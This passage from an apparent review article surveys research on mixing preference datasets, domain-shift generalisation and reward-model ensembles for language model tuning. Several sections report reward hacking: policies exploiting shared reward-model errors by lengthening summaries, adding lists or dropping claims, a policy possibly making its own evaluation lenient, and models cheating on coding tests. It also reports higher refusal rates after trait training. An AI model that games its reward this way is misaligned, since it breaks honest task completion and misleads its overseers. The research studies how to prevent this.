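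A simplified mathematical model shows why a few trusted examples can be enough to overcome errors in a large dataset. In this model, half of the dataset has correct labels and the other half contains a small systematic error. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the error, and fine-tuning on a few correct examples removes only part of it. But those examples can be used to identify a good subset of the dataset, and a model trained on that subset approaches the right answer as the dataset grows. The proof needs as few as four trusted examples, but it assumes a search through every possible subset, which is impractical. It also assumes that enough labels are free of the error, because reweighting the sources could not supply clean labels if every source shared it.

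#### Adding an AI judge to human votes

The method's clearest test of several preference sources combines human votes from Arena with judgements from an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini agreed with the users' votes on 68% of the Arena pairs. The team trained reward models on 45,000 of the human votes, on 110,000 of Gemini's judgements, or on both, and tested them on 547 human votes on specialised requests from Arena.

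With equal weights, the human votes alone gave the lowest loss. Adding 110,000 pairs labelled by Gemini brought no improvement, though the combination did better than Gemini's labels alone. The combination beat the human votes alone only when both used weights that were learned from trusted data and set how much each judgement counted.

This result needs some caution because the test votes came from the same site as the human training votes, which puts Gemini at a disadvantage where its preferences differ from the voters' but are still defensible. The winning combination also had more than three times as many pairs as the human votes alone, and 547 test pairs are too few to measure a small gain precisely.

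Learned weights can overfit. With all 155,577 votes, the method had about 52 weights to adjust for every pair in the target set of 3,000 specialised requests. The first few updates lowered the loss on new requests, but later ones improved only the fit to the target set. This is label overfitting in the learned weights, because chance features of the target set affect how all the other data is weighted.

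One remedy is to predict each pair's weight from its content. A separate language model turns the request and both answers into lists of numbers, and a simple formula with 4,609 parameters converts these into a weight. For science and coding requests, this worked about as well as giving each pair its own weight, and the formula could also weight new pairs. The team learned the weights with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and applied them to reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, which improved at every size.

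#### New chatbots, familiar voters

Another experiment excluded some chatbots from training. The reward model scored their answers, and the team compared the ranking by average score with the ranking from users' votes. Across nine choices of which chatbots to exclude, the median rank correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights chosen to predict individual votes, and 0.95 with weights chosen to reproduce the ranking. Choosing the weights therefore helped the reward model judge answers from new chatbots, although the voters came from the same site and the target used to choose them again gave information about what the test would measure.

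All seven researchers work at least partly for Arena or another firm, Hiddenweights. Arena supplied the votes and would benefit from a method that makes such data more valuable. The researchers evaluated the reward models by their losses and rankings and did not tune a policy against them, so the experiments don't show whether a lower loss on the target task would lead to better answers.

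## Do the tuned models themselves cope better with new tasks?

More accurate reward models don't always produce better policies, so we can only answer this question by testing the tuned policies themselves. The possible gain from adding preference sources depends partly on how much of the benefit of a single source carries over to new tasks.

### What carries over from one domain

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* measures this for five tuning methods and three tasks. A team at the University of Sheffield tuned two open base models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 billion, on preferences from one domain and tested them on another:

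- In summarisation, the preferences concerned summaries of Reddit posts, and the test used news articles.
- In question answering, the preferences came from a forum for engineers, and the test questions came from a forum about cooking.
- In safety, the preferences concerned requests about cybercrime, and the test requests concerned violence and physical harm.

Three of the methods, DPO, KTO and ORPO, learn directly from a fixed set of judgements. The other two, PPO and GRPO, use reinforcement learning to tune the policy against a reward model. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred Llama's summary to the human one after Llama was trained on Reddit data only.

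| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Imitation of good summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

The untuned model already did 29 points worse on news than on Reddit posts, perhaps because the human news summaries are harder to beat. Training with DPO raised the win rate by 45 points on Reddit posts and by 42 points on news, so nearly all of the benefit carried over. The team looks only at the drop in win rate from Reddit posts to news, and concludes that DPO overfits badly to Reddit and GRPO hardly at all. But GRPO's drop is smaller than DPO's because it did worse on Reddit posts, and on news DPO, PPO and GRPO finished within two points of one another. KTO and ORPO also had large drops, of 38.0 and 25.7 points.

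Tuning did open a gap between Reddit posts and news articles for Olmo 3. After learning to imitate news summaries, the model had win rates of 39.6% on Reddit posts and 38.2% on news articles. DPO on the Reddit preferences raised these to 91.0% and 60.4%, so the gain on news was a little over two fifths of the gain on Reddit posts.

In the other two tasks, there was less improvement to carry over. Llama's win rate on cooking questions was 61.4% before any tuning and 61.5% after DPO on the engineers' preferences. A second judge, instructed to penalise answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum, gave the tuned model only 57.6%. When asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, the model wrote mostly about fat, smoke and the risk of fire. In the safety task, the small improvement carried over in full to violence. GRPO with cybercrime preferences raised the share of safe answers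 from 38.4% to 43.9% for cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% for violence.

### Adapting to the new domain has a price

The Sheffield team also tried training on the new domain without collecting any judgements for it. They had a larger teacher model answer each request and labelled its answer as better than the human one. After DPO on such pairs for news articles, Llama's win rate on news rose from 58.1% to 78.5%.

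When the team applied the same teacher to Reddit posts instead, the win rate on news was 62.9%. The teacher's quality therefore explains about 5 points of the improvement, and the switch to news articles explains nearly 16. A tenth of the pairs still gave a win rate of 77.1%, so the number of pairs hardly mattered. A developer who knows the new task in advance may gain more from a little relevant data than from a lot of other data.

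However, news was no longer a new task for these models. They were also trained to do almost exactly what the test measured, since the training pairs marked the teacher's summaries as better than human ones, and the test score was how often a judge preferred the model's summaries to human ones.

The models' higher win rates came with less varied answers. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalised better to unfamiliar requests than imitation did, but produced less varied answers. Using their approach, the Sheffield team sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 requests and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, with 0 for identical meanings. The score was 0.46 after imitation of Reddit summaries, 0.24 after DPO on Reddit preferences, and 0.07 to 0.08 when the methods that learn from fixed pairs used the teacher's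 labels.

The tuned model also wrote similar summaries for different articles. About 10% of its summaries followed a stock pattern that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human summaries. The teacher used the pattern at almost the same rate. The win rate doesn't measure this loss of variety because each comparison covers only two summaries of one article, not the hundreds of others with the same structure.

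The safety task shows that a clear signal from one source can generalise to new kinds of request. Llama, tuned with GRPO on the teacher's labels for requests about violence, gave safe answers to 95.6% of those requests and to 99.8% of requests about cybercrime, which the labels did not cover.

### Giving more weight to tasks that lag behind

All of these policies learned from one preference source at a time. In a mixture, the developer also has to decide how much each dataset should count. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, adjust the shares during training. They first tune a specialist on each dataset with DPO and record its loss on every pair. They then tune one generalist on all the datasets, solving

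$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_i\;\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\{L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_i,z),\,0\}.$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the generalist and of the specialist for dataset $D_i$, $n_i$ is the number of pairs in that dataset, and $L$ is the DPO loss on pair $z$. Because of the inner maximum, a pair stops affecting training once the generalist's loss on it is as low as the specialist's.

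Suppose the specialists have average losses of 0.30 on chat and 0.50 on code, while the generalist has average losses of 0.45 and 0.55 and a higher loss than the specialist on every pair. The generalist lags by 0.15 on chat and 0.05 on code, so chat gains weight even though its loss is lower. The method multiplies each task's weight by $e$ to the power of the lag and rescales, which changes equal weights to 52.5% for chat and 47.5% for code in one step. A smoothing term keeps every task in the mixture.

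The reweighting version of the method takes the same number of pairs from each dataset and multiplies their losses by the weights. The resampling version uses the weights to decide how many pairs to take from each dataset. The difference matters when there are many small datasets. In a test with one safety dataset and ten small coding datasets, reweighting drew only one pair in eleven from the safety data, and at most 90% of the model's answers were non-toxic. Resampling soon raised the share of non-toxic answers to almost 100%.

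In the main experiments, the team tuned Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on three combinations of datasets. The chat data came from Chatbot Arena in the first and third combinations and from UltraFeedback in the second. The coding data came from CodeUltraFeedback and the safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Training | Chat and code | Chat and safety | All three |
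|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
| Best single dataset | 38.8 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| All pairs pooled | 35.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Equal share from each dataset | 35.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 |
| Specialists' weights averaged | 39.4 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Pooling chat and coding preferences produced a worse policy than tuning on either dataset alone, and a slightly worse one than no tuning, because coding scores fell. The best simple mixture depended on the datasets. Equal shares beat plain pooling by 4 points for chat and safety but lost to it by 6 points with all three datasets. Corrado and colleagues highlight an improvement of up to 9.42%, which is their method's lead over equal shares with all three datasets. Its lead over plain pooling is 3.4 points.

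These averages favour mixtures, because the benchmarks cover every task in the mixture and each specialist was trained on only one. Comparing the generalist with each specialist on the specialist's own task is a stricter test. When trained on all three datasets, the reweighted generalist beat the chat specialist on both chat benchmarks and the coding specialist on one of two coding benchmarks, but scored lower than the safety specialist on safety. Training on one dataset may therefore have slightly improved results on another's task, although the generalist also learned from more pairs than any specialist.

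A further experiment with all three datasets separates the stopping rule from the changing shares.

| Shares of the datasets | Without the stopping rule | With the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Adjusted during training (resampling) | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Either change alone brought most of the improvement. Without the stopping rule, the generalist's loss on the coding pairs fell below the specialist's within half a pass through the data, and its score on one coding benchmark ended up lower than before tuning. Corrado and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the coding dataset. If so, much of the method's advantage comes from not training too long on any one source. The stopping point isn't ideal, however, because the specialist's losses come from pairs it trained on three times, and a low loss may partly reflect memorised judgements.

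AutoMixAlign provides no evidence of better performance on new tasks, because each benchmark matches a task in the training data. Its method also uses about twice as many updates as plain pooling, because it trains specialist models, each on a single source. These specialists are a better test of transfer, and they show that tuning on one source can improve or harm an unrelated behaviour. Tuning on coding preferences alone raised the share of non-toxic answers from 51.6% to 76.3%, while tuning on UltraFeedback lowered it to 36.1%.

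#### A mixture can blur what DPO learns

The scores implied by a DPO policy can also be used to judge responses. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, used these scores to test what DPO learns from mixed data. They trained models on five datasets separately and on a mixture with an equal number of pairs from each. Training on the mixture markedly lowered DPO's accuracy on two of the datasets, Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's Helpful. Ordinary reward models trained on the mixture came closer to the accuracy they had reached on each dataset alone.

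*HAF-RM* attributes the drop to DPO picking up the most prominent features of the mixture as a whole. Sampling the datasets evenly may also have left some of them with fewer pairs than in the separate runs, so part of the drop could come from having less data.

DPO models also judged unfamiliar data less accurately than ordinary reward models. After training on one dataset, ordinary reward models chose correctly in 64% to 68% of cases on other datasets of the same broad kind, such as other chat datasets, while DPO models did so in 55% to 61%. These results concern DPO models as judges, and the summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues showed that such accuracy is a poor guide to the answers a policy writes. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a policy tuned directly on mixed data will generalise as well as a reward model trained on the same data.

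### Choosing pairs from five datasets

A developer can also select individual preference pairs instead of weighting whole datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues did this in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025) with five open DPO datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They first tuned models on each dataset with the same training settings. TuluDPO gave the best average over 14 benchmarks. Code-Preference-Pairs gave the best coding scores but did worse on most other tasks.

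The team then had a language model rate the quality and difficulty of every request, and had a reward model score both answers. In four of the datasets, the reward model's scores matched only 70% to 80% of the original choices. For the first version of the new mixture, UltraMix, the team kept only pairs where the request was well written and not very easy, and where the scores matched the original choice. They also removed duplicates and pairs whose chosen answers had relatively low scores.

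This version did worse than TuluDPO on instruction following and coding, so the team relaxed the filters and added 17,000 pairs about mathematics and code, then 3,000 about information seeking and reasoning. The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. The last column of the table shows the average lead over TuluDPO across eight models, calculated from the published scores.

| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Lead over TuluDPO |
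|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.1 | 56.6 | −3.1 |
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 0 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 |
| UltraMix, second version | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UltraMix, final version | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 1.6 |

The final version beat TuluDPO for all eight models, by between 1.1 and 2.5 points. Before the team adjusted the mixture in response to benchmark results, the average lead was only 0.2 points, and the first version did worse than TuluDPO for two models. The later gains may be real, and the team didn't use six of the models to make the adjustments, but it used the same 14 benchmarks to adjust the mixture and to measure the results, so they can't count as new tasks.

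UltraMix had fewer pairs than TuluDPO, so its lead can't come from more data. It could come from better filtering rather than the wider range of sources, because the comparison changes both. Most of UltraMix's pairs come from TuluDPO, which overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback. Like Skywork's pipeline, UltraMix's filters reduce the variety of standards by removing any pair whose original judgement contradicts the reward model.

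Comparing equally large samples from UltraMix and from TuluDPO after the same filtering would show how much the wider range of sources adds.

### Health conversations that helped with code

An OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing models on new tasks. The researchers trained a model to show what they call beneficial traits. A language model generated conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

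The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. One used only standard reinforcement learning data, while the other had 5% of that data replaced with conversations about the traits. The second model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

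The conversations cover many subjects, but one team chose these traits and designed the process that produced the criteria, so the traits aren't strictly several preference sources. The experiment tests the effect of adding a new standard for good answers to a large body of other training, rather than whether several independent judges work better than one.

Another version of the experiment restricted the added 5% to conversations about health. Compared with standard training, this model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. For example, on coding tasks that the model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Transfer to new tasks therefore doesn't always need a variety of domains. The average gain can't be compared directly with the 9.1 points for all twelve domains, because the two figures cover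 different evaluations.

The researchers also trained a model without any health or science conversations in the added data, and it still improved on health evaluations, so overlap in subject matter can't explain all the gains. But as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, a test of deception and a conversation about an honest medical answer reward much the same behaviour, so the standard for a good answer was partly familiar even though the tasks were new.

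A further control kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. Rewarding the traits significantly improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations, while the control significantly improved none. The judging criteria mattered more here than the choice of requests. The comparison between UltraMix and TuluDPO lacks a control of this kind.

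The trait-trained model also refused more often. It refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% after standard training, and its refusal rate in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals don't account for the whole improvement, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

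The large number of evaluations makes the size of the effect look more certain than it is. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, compared with 9.1 points overall. The error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs. The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark. This is a surprising gain from training on such conversations, and it may be partly due to chance differences between the runs. Repeating both training procedures with several random seeds would show how much of the improvement comes from the traits.

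## Do several reward models resist overoptimisation better than one?

A developer can train separate reward models instead of mixing the data from several preference sources, and combine their scores for each answer the policy writes. How much this protects against overoptimisation depends on why the reward models differ, since models trained on the same judgements with different random seeds don't reflect any additional preferences.

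### How to combine the scores

Let $r_1(a), \dots, r_J(a)$ be the scores that $J$ reward models give to answer $a$, and let $\bar r(a)$ be their mean. A developer can use the mean, the median, the minimum $\min_j r_j(a)$, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\bar r(a) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(r_j(a)-\bar r(a)\big)^2.$$

The penalty is the variance of the scores, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. The table applies the four rules to four invented answers, with three reward models and $\lambda = 0.5$. Each rule's top answer is in bold.

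| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10, 2, 0 | **4** | 2 | 0 | −5.3 |
| X | 5, 5, −1 | 3 | **5** | −1 | −1 |
| Y | 3, 3, 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | **2.25** |
| Z | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 |

One very high score is enough for W to win on the mean. The median ignores extreme scores, so X wins with two good scores out of three. The minimum is the most cautious rule because it can't overrate an answer unless every reward model does. If five models each overrated answers 30% of the time, independently, all five would overrate the same answer only 0.24% of the time. But the minimum also rejects a good answer that a single model underrates, and W loses under both the median and the minimum even if it really is the best answer.

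*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out a technical weakness in all these rules except the mean. Under Bradley-Terry training, all of a reward model's scores for a request can shift by a constant without changing the loss, and the constant can differ between models. If the third model's scores in the example all rise by 10, the mean still chooses W, but the minimum chooses X instead of Z, and the median chooses W instead of X. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

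#### Averaging weights instead of scores

With any of these rules, every reward model has to score every answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this cost by averaging the models' weights. If $\theta_j$ are the weights of reward model $j$, the combined score comes from a single model:

$$r(a;\bar\theta), \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_j.$$

When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, a model's score changes roughly in proportion, so the averaged model's score is close to the mean of the separate models' scores. With larger changes the two can differ, so weight averaging is not just a faster way to calculate the mean.

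The method relies on the models having started from the same pretrained weights. To see why, suppose a toy network scores an answer as $v \times w \times x$, where $x$ is some feature of the answer. One copy has $v = 1$ and $w = 2$, and another has $v = -1$ and $w = -2$. Both give the score $2x$, but averaging their weights gives $v = w = 0$, so every answer scores zero. Separately pretrained networks can differ in this way even when they behave alike. According to *WARM*, models fine-tuned from the same pretraining stay "linearly mode connected", which means that the weights on a straight line between them also work well. The models can therefore be fine-tuned with different settings, but plain weight averaging is unsuitable if their pretraining differs.

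### Different seeds, same judgements

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) adapted the experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a large gold model stands in for people. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 requests. In one version of the data, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then trained each of five reward models on all the pairs. The reward models had 44 million parameters each in the main experiments and differed only in random seed, which set the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training data.

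The team first used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples per request. The five models together gave a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single model when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold reward did not decline with the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it did with the mean when the labels were noisy. The shape of the reward curves is more informative than the percentage gains, which depend on where the reward scale puts zero.

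Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalising disagreement between its models reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without any notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, and the tuned policy was then clearly worse. The ensemble still helped when each of its reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy.

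The larger gain with noisy labels suggests that the ensemble mainly reduced label overfitting. A reward model that memorises some of the reversed labels will overrate certain bad answers, and the seed can influence which ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more general explanation by bounding the difference in expected reward between two tuned policies by the distance between their reward functions, measured on the original model's answers. If averaging brings the proxy closer to the gold reward, more of the gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. But the five reward models were all trained on the same labels, so they could still share errors.

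### Different pretraining runs

A shared pretrained model is another possible cause of shared errors. To measure its effect, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in random seed, which also determined their sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each model with five seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful dialogue, and writing summaries consistent with their source.

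The 25 models had similar accuracies in ordinary tests, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 points depending on the task and size. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose differently more than half the time in both the Reddit and the dialogue task, at every size. They still agreed far more often than the one time in 16 expected by chance.

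Reward models with the same pretraining also shared errors. They scored each other's chosen answers higher than reward models with different pretraining did. During reinforcement learning, the reward models differed more and more in how they ranked the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

The team compared single reward models with ensembles of five that differed in either fine-tuning seed or pretraining. The table covers the largest of these reward models, with ensemble scores averaged, and shows how often the chosen Reddit summary beat one from the original policy. An even larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences, judged the summaries.

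| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The share of comparisons lost was about a third lower with the ensemble of five pretraining runs than with the single model, and more than half of that improvement came from varying the pretraining. The rule for combining the models' scores mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, although the more cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on Reddit summaries.

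With reinforcement learning, the judge's score often fell even as the training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and less with ensembles whose members differed in fine-tuning seed. With ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, it happened only when the reward models were the smallest size. A second judge, PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, also rated the ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation. The first judge had evidently missed some of it, probably because it had learned some of the same errors as the reward models.

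### Errors that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that after training for helpfulness, about half of the tuned policies' answers contained lists, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three of its members. In the preference data, only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. The annotators therefore showed no obvious preference for lists, but several reward models still rewarded them.

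Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. The annotators had slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, but tuning greatly amplified both tendencies. In the factual task, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is easier to keep consistent. The ensemble helped little there, since every reward model rewarded the same strategy.

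Cautious combination rules can't prevent such failures if all the reward models extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose three models are trained on summaries of two to five sentences and learn to give 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 points per sentence, but summaries stop improving after five sentences. The minimum rule gives a summary of five sentences 4 points and one of twelve 9.6, so it still scores the longer one higher. The disagreement penalty grows with length, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the combined score keeps rising until the summary has about 37 sentences. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where tuning can take a policy.

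### Why the two papers sound different

Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both found that several reward models did better than one, and that reinforcement learning was harder to control than best-of-n. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do. Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues state in their title that ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking.

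Part of the difference comes from the source of the labels. The gold model in the first study both labelled the training pairs and scored the final answers. If it scored long answers too highly, the evaluation would have counted extra length as an improvement. The second team had more ways to find shared errors because it used human judgements and an evaluator from outside the preference data, and examined the answers directly.

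The two teams also measured reinforcement learning differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold reward during training, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues note that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its KL divergence. Their policies therefore had more opportunity to exploit the reward models than those of Coste and colleagues.

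The first study is good evidence that training reward models with more seeds is worthwhile for a developer with a fixed set of noisy labels. It is weak evidence about biases in the labels themselves, and neither study varied the source of the judgements.

### Several experts inside one reward model

In *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), an ensemble of four separate reward models took 4.04 times as long as one model to score a batch of answers. The paper's alternative starts with a single language model and makes eight copies, called experts, of some of its internal layers. One shared expert is always active and contributes 75% of the output of these layers. For each token, the model also selects two, four or six of the other seven experts.

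After training the model on preference pairs, Fu and Xue average its eight experts' weights to form an ordinary reward model. The shared expert again makes up 75% of the average, and up to 200 more training steps on 1,000 of the pairs determine how much each of the others contributes. Training takes about twice as long as for a single reward model, but scoring takes no longer.

The policies were tuned with reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.1 nano compared the answers. The table gives results for the version with six selected experts. The ensembles contained four reward models with different seeds.

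| Policy compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned against one reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Tuned against four, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Tuned against four, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Tuned against four, mean minus penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The mean was the strongest of the three ensembles here, unlike in the noisy-label experiment by Coste and colleagues. The version with four selected experts won 11.8% of comparisons against the mean and lost 17.1%. Fu and Xue also compared their method with weight averaging, using three reward models with different learning rates. Their versions with four or six selected experts generally reached higher gold rewards than weight averaging.

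However, the gold reward still declined after its peak, and the result depended on the shared expert's weight. With a weight of 10% instead of 75%, the proxy reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell. The reward models compared were also weak. The single model, built on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, chose correctly in only 44.6% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which is worse than random guessing. The gold model learned from the same preference data as the models under test, so it may have shared some of their errors. All the experts learned from one set of judgements, so the method is another way to get more out of a single preference source.

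### Judges from different model families

Language models from different developers differ in pretraining data, design and later training, so their errors might overlap less than those of models that differ only in seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this by tuning a Qwen model on primary-school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. That model and three fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families evaluated each solution, and the reward was the average log-probability that the four assigned to answering "Yes".

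The combined reward was smoother than a reward from one evaluator, and at first the policy solved more problems. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Averaging log-probabilities is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined probability is 31%, compared with 75% for a plain average. The policy must therefore have found wrong solutions that no evaluator strongly doubted, or, because it was one of the four evaluators, have made its own evaluation too lenient. The evaluators were also small, and stronger ones might have rejected more of these solutions.

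#### Four judges that count as one and a half

Afrin and Shihab measured how much the errors of five existing reward models overlap. Three were based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Small language models wrote 32 answers to each request, the reward models chose one, and a judge model from the Llama family estimated its quality. The table compares one DeBERTa model with a panel of two DeBERTa models plus Gemma and Mistral. The shortfall is the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best of the 32.

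| Model writing the answers | Judges | Effective number | Overrating | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four judges therefore counted as about 1.5 independent ones. With SmolLM2, the panel cut the overrating by a third but the shortfall by only 10%. With Qwen, it cut them by 46% and 16%. These results compare particular panels, so the larger panel may also have done better because Gemma or Mistral was a better judge.

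The effective number also depends on which judge measures quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. A developer using only one judge could reach quite different conclusions about the same panel depending on which judge they chose.

A second experiment avoided this problem by checking answers to mathematics problems exactly. It tested all 31 possible combinations of one to five reward models, so the comparison no longer depended on which models were chosen. Averaging the scores of all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), or about three and a half more correct answers on the 120 test problems.

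| Rule for choosing among 32 answers | Correct out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model, chosen on separate data | 9 |
| CARE, a method that models shared errors | 11 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the measured error covariances | 13 |

At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems, so even the best rules missed most of the available gains. The mean and the more elaborate rules differed by only one problem, which is far too little to show which is better. The mean's lead over the best single reward model is also uncertain. The clearest benefit was again that the panel's scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less.

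The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so these results may not hold for stronger models. The results also come from choosing among finished answers rather than tuning a model. Afrin and Shihab tuned policies in a small DPO pilot, but it tested whether disagreement between judges helps to select training pairs, and three seeds were too few to show whether it does.

#### Nine strong judges do little better

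Larger judges also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main tasks, the judges decided how two sentences relate or which explanation is more plausible, and 100 people had labelled each item. Another test used pairs of answers from RewardBench. The last column estimates how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges' errors were independent.

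| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations, AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Answer pairs, RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge nearly matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three tests. A developer would need reliable labels to identify the best judge, so a panel can still be a sensible choice when no such labels exist.

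Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce the overlap in their errors. On MNLI, the average correlation between errors was 0.39 for judges from different families and about 0.44 for judges from the same family. The strongest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the average correlation.

Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they contradicted the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these items may have been ambiguous sentences on which people disagreed, but on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent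 voting.

Nobody optimised answers against these nine judges, so the experiment measures how much their errors overlap, not how well they would resist overoptimisation. Most of the tests with different model families also use questions that have a correct answer, so they show how far errors cancel but provide little evidence about combining different ideas of what people want.

### Pairwise choices and attribute scores

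Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, used two kinds of judgement. The Skywork80K dataset records which of two answers is better, while HelpSteer2 rates individual answers for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The team kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appear in Skywork80K, so the attribute scores added new judgements but no new requests or answers.

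Their reward model has a shared network that turns a request $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of numbers $f(x,y)$. One output layer, with weights $w_S$, gives an overall score, and another, with weights $W_M$, predicts the attribute scores $s$. Training minimises the sum of two losses, each averaged over its own dataset:

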